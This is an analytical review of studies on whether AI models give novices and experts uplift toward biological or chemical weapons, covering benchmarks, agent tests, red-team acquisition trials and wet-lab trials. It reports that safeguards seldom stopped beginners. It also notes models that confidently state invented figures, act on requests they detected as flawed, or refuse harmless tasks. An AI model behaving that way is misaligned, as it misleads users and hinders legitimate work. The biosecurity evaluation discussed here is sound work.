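Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their study supports this better for expertise than for tacit knowledge. Beginners using models answered hard questions that they could not have answered with the web alone. The models did better still on their own, so beginners could gain more by learning to use existing models well. The measured uplift is therefore a cautious estimate of what these models could provide on such tests.

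But like other benchmarks, these tests did not require people to choose the questions or do the laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, beginners with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners without them.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past safeguards, and infer that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the lack of complaints in written responses is weak evidence, since participants didn't have to mention refusals that caused them little trouble. Many of the questions also concerned laboratory problems that legitimate scientists have, which a model might reasonably help with while refusing an openly malicious request. The result does show that mid-2025 safeguards seldom kept beginners in a test from getting help with sensitive biology.

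### Agents that run biological software

If a beginner can use only part of what a model can do, one option is to leave more of the work to the model. RAND has tested this in two studies of agents. Neither study included people doing the same tasks, so they measure what agents can do, not uplift.

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on preparing DNA sequences for a benchtop synthesiser, a laboratory machine that makes short pieces of DNA. The agents worked with a simulated version of its controls and also wrote laboratory protocols. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. According to the blog post *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), models released before GPT-5 repeatedly made one small mistake that would have ruined the result, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini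 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

RAND also had one design made in a laboratory. The design, for a harmless fluorescent protein, came from an agent running the older o3 model and worked in bacteria after minor changes to the agent's protocol. This is good evidence that an agent's output can work in a laboratory, but weaker evidence that a beginner could get the same result. Somebody had to see which changes the protocol needed, and they may have been minor only to a person who knew what to look for. Four of the models refused every request about a more sensitive target, and two of the older models refused even the harmless task about half the time.

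The second study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), tested seven newer models on specialised biological software, which normally takes training to use. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with three whose weights anyone can download.

The agents first had to choose suitable software. On 32 plain questions about which program performs a given function, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they could pick from a list, and slightly lower when they had to name the program themselves. On 29 questions set in a realistic research scenario, scores fell to roughly 30–70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of realism, because Lee and colleagues wrote the scenarios as separate questions instead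 of adding context to the plain ones, and the scenarios may have been harder for other reasons.

The agents then had to operate two programs, one that scores changes to proteins and one that designs new proteins. Each model had ten attempts at every version of a task. Many succeeded often, but few did so every time, and failures usually came from a single mistake. For example, Grok 4.3 often abandoned one task because it assumed the computer was too weak, although its instructions stated otherwise. In SecureBio's own tests, agents could likewise use protein design software effectively but not consistently.

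Lee and colleagues wrote prompts with increasing biological detail to imitate users with different amounts of knowledge. More detail did not reliably help. It improved results for a harmless protein when the prompt spelled out exactly what the design had to preserve, but on a more complicated protein the agents did worse as the prompts got longer. The researchers suspect that the extra information led the agents to focus on one source of data and neglect another they also needed. Even a user who knows a lot of biology may therefore struggle to guess what to tell an agent. These results don't show that expertise is useless, because the study varied only the initial prompt and did not test how an expert would respond when the agent went wrong.

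Lee and colleagues think that a diligent person who asked follow-up questions could have prevented many of the failures, even without knowing the software. In the question tests, however, people made the results worse. The difference may be due to how visible the mistakes are. A user can notice that an agent has given up or skipped an instruction without knowing any biology, but a beginner looking at ten plausible statements about virology has nothing to check them against. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same agents to beginners and experts.

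Small failures add up over a long project. If an agent completes each of five stages 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If a person catches half of the failures, each stage succeeds 90% of the time and all five succeed 59% of the time. Running the agent again is easy, but somebody has to recognise which attempt was right. Lee and colleagues could do this because they had correct answers or fixed criteria to score against, which a person designing something new would not have.

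The tasks were also easier than real design work because the software was already installed and nobody tested whether the proteins would function. But the agents received one prompt and no further help, so the results probably understate what a person and an agent could do together.

### GPT-5 and the scientists who ran its experiments

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) extended this division of labour to the wet lab. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested GPT-5 on a harmless and very common procedure for copying genes in bacteria. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 versions of one step, scientists carried them out, and the model received the results before proposing more. After five rounds, and one separate round on a second step, OpenAI reported that the best combination produced 79 times as many verified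 copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

Most of that gain came from the second step, where the best of 13 suggestions the model made at once gave a 36-fold improvement. Five rounds of feedback on the first step gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The change to the first step was more original, but OpenAI does not expect it to replace the standard method for most purposes. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't know what the same scientists would have found in as many experiments of their own.

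Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes the same split, in which the model suggested changes and people did the laboratory work. OpenAI describes the human role as carrying out the protocols and uploading the data, but its own account shows that people also chose the problem and the measure of success, wrote the fixed instructions, and decided how to check the results. They also postponed proposals that needed materials they didn't have.

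That checking mattered a great deal because the first screen measured each version only once. When the scientists retested the best eight, many of the improvements shrank, as usually happens when one picks the highest of many noisy measurements. The scientists knew to retest, and they then repeated the final experiments three times. A beginner might have trusted the first impressive number and based the next round on it.

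OpenAI and its partners also tried a robot that turned written instructions into physical actions. Using one of the model's early proposals, the robot achieved a 2.13-fold relative improvement, compared with 2.39-fold by hand. But its absolute yields were about ten times lower, which OpenAI attributes to factors such as imprecise liquid handling and the subtleties of handling cells.

A later project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo reduced the manual work much further. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the model directed experiments in an automated laboratory, while people only had to prepare, load and unload materials. R&D World notes that practical laboratory work still involves details outside the model's reach. A beginner would need less manual skill with this arrangement, but would have to get a company that has already built and staffed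 such a laboratory to run the work.

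## Whether AI-assisted written plans would work

Unlike the tests in the previous section, a plan for a whole project has no answer key, so specialists have to judge whether it would work. Their opinion is the only result such a study can produce, because nobody can ethically carry out a weapon plan to test it. Plans that people write with AI have improved since 2023, but graders who look for fatal errors in them still find some.

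### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

The early studies tested models that developers replaced long ago, so the scores are out of date. The study designs are still useful because they explain why later trials are set up the way they are.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise in which Massachusetts Institute of Technology students without scientific training had an hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Its co-authors included Kevin Esvelt, who later supplied transcripts to the New York Times. The chatbots suggested candidate pathogens and pointed the students towards laboratory methods, which showed that they would discuss the subject. But the exercise had no comparison group, and nobody graded the answers as a plan, so it did not show that the students had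 come any closer to being able to cause a pandemic.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) added a comparison group. Thirty-six people in teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work each. Some teams had the web and one of two language models, and the others had only the web. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with one model scored slightly below the web-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was workable. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. With about four teams in each group, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant.

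OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken some biology. All of them could use the web, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version of the model and the students used the standard version in ChatGPT, so any difference between the two groups' gains could partly come from the model version. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised the completeness of their answers by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant, but each comparison was between groups of only about 25 people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations,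 which is usually considered a large effect. The results are therefore compatible with moderate help for both groups.

### Anthropic's acquisition trials of 2025

Anthropic then ran its own trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), the company reported that its model gave novices some help, but that even the highest-scoring plan "still included critical mistakes" that would have made it fail in practice.

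A few months later, Anthropic repeated the acquisition trials for Claude Opus 4, alongside expert red teaming and automated tests. This time the company could not rule out that the model gave novices meaningful help, and it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

These two findings conflict less than they appear to. The groups in such trials had 8 to 10 people. If all ten plans in a group contain a fatal error, the true share of workable plans among similar people could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Ten failures therefore offer little reassurance to a company that expects many thousands of users. A written trial also normally ends when the participant submits the plan, whereas people in a real project can notice that something has gone wrong and try again, so an error judged fatal on paper may not be fatal in practice.

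### A protocol with 18 ways to fail

The later trials set a narrower and harder task. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus by a published method. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

The table shows the average number of critical failures. Its last column, an illustration rather than a trial result, gives the chance that a protocol would pass all 18 checks if each check were equally hard and independent of the others.

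| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days allowed | Mean critical failures | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | – | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's bar for a notable result | – | – | 1.8 | 15% |

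No participant wrote a complete protocol. The two best protocols, one written with Opus 4.6 and one with Mythos Preview, had two critical failures each, and nearly all the others had at least four. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that. This threshold is fairly cautious, since most protocols from a group that just met it could still fail.

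The true chance is lower than the last column shows if some checks are much harder than others, as seems likely. If some people are much better than others, it is higher, because the good ones make few errors of any kind. The column still shows why a fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is real progress in writing but makes almost no difference to whether the protocol works. Most of the practical gain would come from removing the last few errors.

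The point scores look more alarming than the failure counts. The Mythos Preview group earned about 64% of the points on average, and an internet-only control group of six people earned about 37%. Anthropic reports this difference as significant. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives 68% for the agent runs and 27% for a control group, probably the one from the older Opus 4.5 trial. In that trial, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. A protocol with 64% of the points and four fatal errors doesn't work, so the score doesn't measure how close a group came to a working protocol. Such a protocol may still be a much better starting point for somebody who can find the errors.

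Differences between models are less certain than the difference between having a model and not having one. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the conditions differed, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day. With ten people in each group, a couple of weak participants could also account for much of the gap. The same caution applies to the improvement with Mythos Preview.

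Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with a wider set of tools, and they scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols that biologists wrote with the same model. On average, then, the extra tools made up for whatever a PhD biologist added. The model's protocols were more consistent, with three to five critical failures each, but the best biologist's had only two. This fits the question tests, where the typical user held the model back, except that here at least one person clearly improved on it.

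### Whole scenarios and the experts' ratings

Participants in a protocol trial are told what to make. In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists had to choose the idea themselves and had up to 16 hours to work out a whole catastrophic scenario. Outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have counted a single plan as notable if graders thought that the model had contributed a lot to it, that somebody could credibly carry it out, and that it was distinguishable from what earlier models had produced.

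The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were much like those of earlier models. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps that specialists could see. Finding no such plan is stronger evidence than an average would be, because one success among ten would have contradicted it. But the success rate among such people could still be one in ten or even one in five, and a group with several biologists could discard its bad plans if it could recognise them.

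More experienced people got further with the same model. Over a dozen specialists in virology, immunology and biosecurity tried to develop a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview, and most produced a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. Closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. Their median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, which meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

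Specialists reach a nearly workable plan and ordinary PhD biologists don't, probably in part because specialists have more expertise. But some of the gap may come from the grading. The specialists rated plans they had helped to make, while outsiders graded the biologists' plans, and people tend to be kinder to their own work. Anthropic also notes that experts can already construct largely feasible scenarios, so a feasible plan from an expert is weak evidence that the model made it feasible.

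### The judgment that graders found missing

Graders and red teamers kept finding the same few faults. They thought the models lacked the judgment a senior scientist uses to decide what is worth trying. Ignorance of biology was not a prominent fault, and they praised the models' grasp of the published literature.

The most consistent complaint about Mythos Preview was that it tended to propose elaborate approaches over simple ones that were more likely to work. One evaluator said that some of its technical suggestions would have guaranteed failure. Every extra step in a plan is another opportunity to fail. If each step in a hypothetical project works 90% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time and a twenty-step plan 12%. Someone without experience would probably think the twenty-step plan looks more professional.

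The model also didn't reliably separate ideas that could work from those that couldn't. It could produce many ideas quickly, and it tended to develop whatever the user proposed. A specialist can use a long list because she discards most of it, but a beginner who has to pick one idea may be worse off with a long, mostly unworkable list than with a short one from a textbook.

The third fault was calibration, the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often it is right. Chemists who tested the later model Mythos 5 told Anthropic that it presented calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, interpolated them or made them up. The only way to tell was to recalculate them independently, and someone who can do that has much less need for the model's numbers.

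A beginner who tries to compensate by being suspicious of everything may also doubt decisions that are sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan contains 40 technical decisions, of which 4 are fatally wrong. An expert who spots each wrong one 90% of the time has a 66% chance of finding all four (0.9⁴). A beginner who spots each one half the time has a 6% chance (0.5⁴). If the beginner also doubts a quarter of the 36 sound decisions, he ends up with about 11 suspicions, of which only 2 are correct. If he changes the other 9 decisions, he may well break a part of the plan that was fine.

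Asking the model to check itself helps only somewhat. Reviewers of Mythos 5 had to push it repeatedly before it revised over-optimistic plans, and it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. It often detected a scientific flaw that testers had planted in a request but carried out the request anyway. The later Mythos 5.1 revised its plans readily when challenged, but the user still has to know what to challenge. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried them forward.

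Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) shows the same problem among biologists with graduate degrees. He asked them to predict the consequences of a biological risk outside their own field. Those who used language models did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because the models' false statements misled them. This suggests that a biology degree offers limited protection against such errors when the subject is unfamiliar. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that using the models made predictions worse.

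Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could reduce some of Mythos 5's weaknesses, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Its poor choices about what to attempt are harder to fix this way, because there is no simple rule to check them against.

### Mythos 5 and a closer decision

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, because the model lacked the necessary judgment. Two months later the company evaluated Mythos 5 and reached the same conclusion, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It placed Mythos 5 near the threshold and thought the model might now be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas.

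The strongest evidence that AI can help biologists work outside their specialty came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

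Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But there were only six teams, and if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck alone. So the exercise can't show that generalists do better with the model, although it does count against specialists keeping a large advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure whether specialists would have won without it. Anthropic's interpretation assumes they would have, which is plausible for a task in their own field.

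The model did less well in the weapon-related trial. Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, a person with operational experience and an expert user of language models. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help at most stages, and the least help in acquisition and production. All five chose the same general class of agent, and graders found critical gaps in every plan.

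This design improves on the Mythos Preview trial, in which ten biologists worked alone, because a serious group would probably divide the work in much this way. The two exercises are still hard to compare. The crop teams had a well-defined problem, and graders compared them with one another, whereas the weapon teams had to find their own idea and were graded on whether it would work. A model could easily make up for missing specialist knowledge in the crop exercise but fail to do so in the weapon exercise, where choosing the idea matters more.

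Anthropic ran a smaller trial on chemical weapons, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Their plans looked plausible but depended on untested physical assumptions and ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve. Across the chemical tests, users with more expertise benefited more from the model.

Anthropic said it kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 mainly because the model's open-ended ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely offered anything reviewers thought was new. When it went beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Anthropic added that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs worked.

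It also argued that AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific work from a model takes both scientific expertise and skill with language models. The second point is persuasive for a lone beginner but less so for CB-2, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, because such a team could hire an expert user, as Anthropic did for its exercises.

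### A threshold that changed along the way

The April and June decisions are hard to compare because Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 between them, from giving significant help to substituting for scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new definition.

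This matters for Mythos 5 in particular because Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Under the old wording, that sounds a lot like significant help. The old definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so Mythos 5 might not have met it, but the case that it did would have been much stronger than under the new definition.

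Anthropic reasonably argued, before Mythos 5 came out, that the old wording was too broad. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts substitution for experts as a sensible main scenario but worries about looking at that path alone. The worry seems justified, because a model could make a team that already has its specialist more dangerous by making its work faster or more likely to succeed. A test of whether the model can replace the specialist isn't designed to detect this.

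### From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2

The models released since June have brought smaller changes. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, the company was again more confident that the model fell short. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher. Two chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0.

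Anthropic also repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, which reversed the earlier ranking. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise while specialists keep a modest edge. For example, the specialists noticed a trade-off the model had not mentioned between several changes to the plant.

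The two exercises together support that conclusion better than either does alone. But with only eleven teams and the same problem in both exercises, nobody can say how far the result extends to other fields. The specialists' remaining advantage may also look small in an average score but still decide whether a design works, if it comes mainly from noticing an interaction that everyone else misses.

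In another test, scientists on fellowships at Anthropic tried to design a novel or enhanced agent. Mythos 5.1 contributed a lot to the design work, and the fellows said it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, which earlier testers had seldom reported. But the resulting plans were only marginally feasible, with significant protocol and operational gaps. The fellows also needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Reviewers elsewhere still found large numerical errors, guesses presented as facts, and the same design repeated whatever they asked.

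Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic reported that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The newest results come from the planning exercise with Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Anthropic reported, as quoted by thezvi, that 13 participants in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. An expert team wrote the highest-rated report. The model supported literature reviews and computer analysis very well, but it gave wrong assessments of how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

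Participants' belief that a task would have been impossible without the model doesn't show what they would have done without it. Seven of nine people had also said the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1 would have been impossible. The graders' time estimates are also hard to compare. They put the work done with Mythos 5.2 at 15 working days, and the crop exercise with the older and weaker Mythos 5 at 72.5. That difference surely reflects the tasks and graders more than the models. The feasibility of the reports has remained similarly low, and experts still find much the same kind of fault in them.

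OpenAI's recent results are less direct evidence about planning, because they are mostly test scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models have scored far above experts since 2025. One difference may be that test-takers have to produce an answer in OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, while in the virology test they can judge statements written by an expert. Producing the diagnosis is closer to what a person checking a plan has to do. But GPT-5.3-Codex is from early in the year, and newer models may well have caught up with experts.

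### How much the Mythos 5.1 decision rests on a few people

Outside reviewers who read the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They were less satisfied with how the company had reached its decision, which depended almost entirely on experts' opinions of the model's judgment and originality. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have been involved. Only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0, so the single 0 lowers the average from 3 to 2.

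Anthropic has good reason to rely on experts, because its automated tests hardly distinguish the recent models any more. On one set of long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the dip to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme rewards, and didn't think the model had become less capable. Red teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had tested, so the scores may no longer reflect the differences experts notice.

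The reviewers replied that this would become impractical as models improve faster and companies have less time before release, and they wanted new automated tests of the real bottlenecks. They are right about the timing, but it isn't clear that anyone knows how to write such a test. Poor judgment about which idea to pursue is hard to define in a marking scheme, which is presumably why it is among the last weaknesses graders still find.

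The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understates what the models can do. The test compares models with 57 skilled people at designing new genetic sequences with a desired property. The people had two to three hours, while the models had two hours and about $50 of computation at list prices. The reviewers estimated that a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750. Anthropic's own results lend their suspicion some support. When it gave models a longer budget and graded examples of earlier attempts, Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra computation.

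The reviewers' most serious objection was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the biological and chemical assessment. For other risks, such as models acting on their own, the company had given outside testers a version of Mythos 5.1 before release. The reviewers proposed that an independent body at least see the unpublished data and ask questions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. This seems the most useful of their suggestions, because much of the evidence is expert opinion about plans that Anthropic can't responsibly publish. More experts would make the average rating steadier, but an outsider could also check whether the errors in the plans would really make them fail.

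The larger groups in the Mythos 5.2 exercise partly answer the complaint about sample size. thezvi also agreed with the decision to keep that model below CB-2, but asked what result would have changed it. Anthropic did publish one such threshold for Mythos Preview in April. It would have treated a score of 4 out of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. By September no expert had given any of its models a 4. That criterion is clear, but it depends on experts recognising world-class advice in a conversation. It would have missed the evidence for substitution in the crop exercise, which came from comparing what the teams produced.

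## What beginners achieve in the laboratory with AI

Graders can find errors in a written plan, but they can't tell whether a beginner could carry out a correct one. Two published studies come closer to testing this. Both gave beginners harmless work to do in a real laboratory, and let half of them use a model while the others had only the web. One was a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre in New Mexico, and the other was Active Site's trial with 153. In both, people with models tended to get further, but neither study found a statistically significant increase in the number who finished everything.

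### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the web and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and five could use only the web. Their task was to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. It took about three days because the bacteria had to grow overnight and each day's work depended on the day before. The researchers supplied everything the task required, and a technician had checked beforehand that it worked.

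Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the web. After those who failed were allowed a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. (The paper's text gives one second-attempt success for the web-only group, but its table shows two, which fits the total.) When the researchers tested the finished samples, they found the protein in three from the ChatGPT group and two from the web-only group.

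ChatGPT users led by two people on the first attempt, but by only one, three to two, at the end. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users would have led by two or more on the first attempt about 26% of the time by chance, and by one or more at the end half of the time. With groups of five, chance is an unlikely explanation only for a gap of at least four people.

Specialists also stepped in when somebody was stuck, for example by helping to word a prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. That was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people get stuck, but it means the results describe beginners with some expert help. That help may have narrowed the gap between the groups by getting people without a model past problems they couldn't solve alone. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups, but warned that their help had made it look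 easier than it was.

Their observations are more useful than the counts. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, expecting beginners to prefer it to text, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. It also invented equipment details, often telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then complained that its long, over-detailed answers slowed them down.

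A beginner will notice if the model describes a button that doesn't exist. She loses some time and perhaps some trust in the model, whereas a wrong quantity might ruin her experiment without her knowing it. The researchers suggest that developers could have models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. This would probably hinder students more than attackers, because manufacturers publish manuals and videos.

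The researchers offer a rule of thumb, rather than a power calculation, for how many people should be in the group with the model. The number is about one divided by the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance means 100 people. The rule is loose because an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often beginners succeed. If the true success rate were also 1%, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing no successes.

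### 153 beginners for eight weeks

Active Site's trial gave beginners much more time and no technical help. Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area. About half studied a biological subject, and about a third studied another technical subject. Hong and colleagues report that participants averaged about 5 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Those who took a non-verbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a norm of 100. Participants had somewhat less education than the STEM graduate in Anthropic's CB-1 definition, but they were not a random sample of the public.

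The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in pipetting, or measuring out very small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing over several rounds), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a larger molecule) and virus production. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself, and Active Site notes that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. The last task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample.

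Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and work on several tasks in parallel, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Safety staff watched them without giving technical advice. The rules barred study at home, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the model group and 12 from the web-only group. The main analysis counts them as failures unless they had already succeeded. The researchers also lowered the standard for virus production after the trial ended, because the amounts of material they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic. They did this before they knew who had used a model, so the change shouldn't favour either group, though it raises the raw success rate somewhat.

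| Task | With models | Web only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

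The last row, four people against five, shows what the researchers had registered in advance as the main outcome. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The cell culture result is the best evidence that the models helped with any task. The difference of nearly 14 percentage points just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and became significant (P = 0.025) when the researchers looked only at the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 25 people it leaves out nearly all failed at cell culture in both groups, so removing them makes the same difference stand out more clearly. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models helped with none of them, at least one of four independent tests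 would still come out this favourable about one time in five.

Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and needed fewer attempts. The median participant succeeded around day 31 with models and day 45 without, which left a typical web-only participant less than two weeks of the eight-week trial for virus production. In the pipetting task, the median number of attempts was five with models and eight without. Nearly everyone who can learn to pipette eventually does, so the models mostly saved time on that task.

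Based on the raw counts, having the models raised the odds of success in cell culture, the task where they helped most clearly, by a factor of about 1.8. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had a similar effect (an odds ratio of 1.9), although both estimates are imprecise.

### Further along, but no more finishers

Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, from starting each task to succeeding at it. A larger share of the model group than of the control group completed every step except the final one in molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the same exception.) A separate analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people advance.

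The AI group could be ahead at 21 of the 22 steps and still finish slightly less often because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few more people who start a task and keep going will raise the count at every step. The evidence is therefore closer to four results than to 22, and in three of the four tasks the AI group also had a higher final success rate. Ten people in each group reached the trial's registered halfway milestone for virus production, which is not among the 22 steps.

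The number of finishers also depends on whether the same people succeed at every task. If success on the three core tasks were independent, multiplying the success rates would give 2.0% with models and 1.2% without, or one or two people in each group. In fact, four people finished with models and five without, so success was concentrated in a few capable or persistent people.

Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt virus production, so the finishers were those who completed both cloning and virus production, the last core task. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning, but only 4 did both. In the web-only group, 9 produced the virus, 14 completed the cloning, and 5 did both. More people in the model group produced the virus, but fewer of them happened to have also completed the cloning. If one more person in the model group had finished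 and one fewer in the web-only group, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

The pooled analysis tries to address this problem by combining all five tasks. It assumes that the models' effects on different tasks are related, so a fairly clear result, such as the one for cell culture, helps to estimate the less clear ones. For finishing the core tasks, this changes the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The better-known figure of 1.42 is the prediction for a typical task outside the trial.

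Across all five tasks, people with models succeeded 150 times out of a possible 385, and people without them 129 times out of 380. That is a ratio of only about 1.15, so neither figure means that people with models succeeded 42% more often. The prediction is higher partly because a new task might be hard, whereas most people succeed at the easy tasks anyway, which leaves little room for a large ratio. The prediction is also an average over a range of possible ratios, and a long tail of high values pulls it up.

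The pooled estimate, read with its interval, is still the best single summary of how much the models helped. Among web-only participants, 6.6% finished the core tasks. A ratio of 1.32 would raise that to 8.7% with models, and the top of the interval would raise it to about 15.5%. So if the pooled analysis is right, mid-2025 models probably helped a little and might have doubled the number of finishers, but at least five out of six beginners would still have failed to finish within eight weeks.

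### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They spent more time with the models than on any single website and searched the web less than the other group. Use ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 million tokens over the trial (a token is a word or part of a word).

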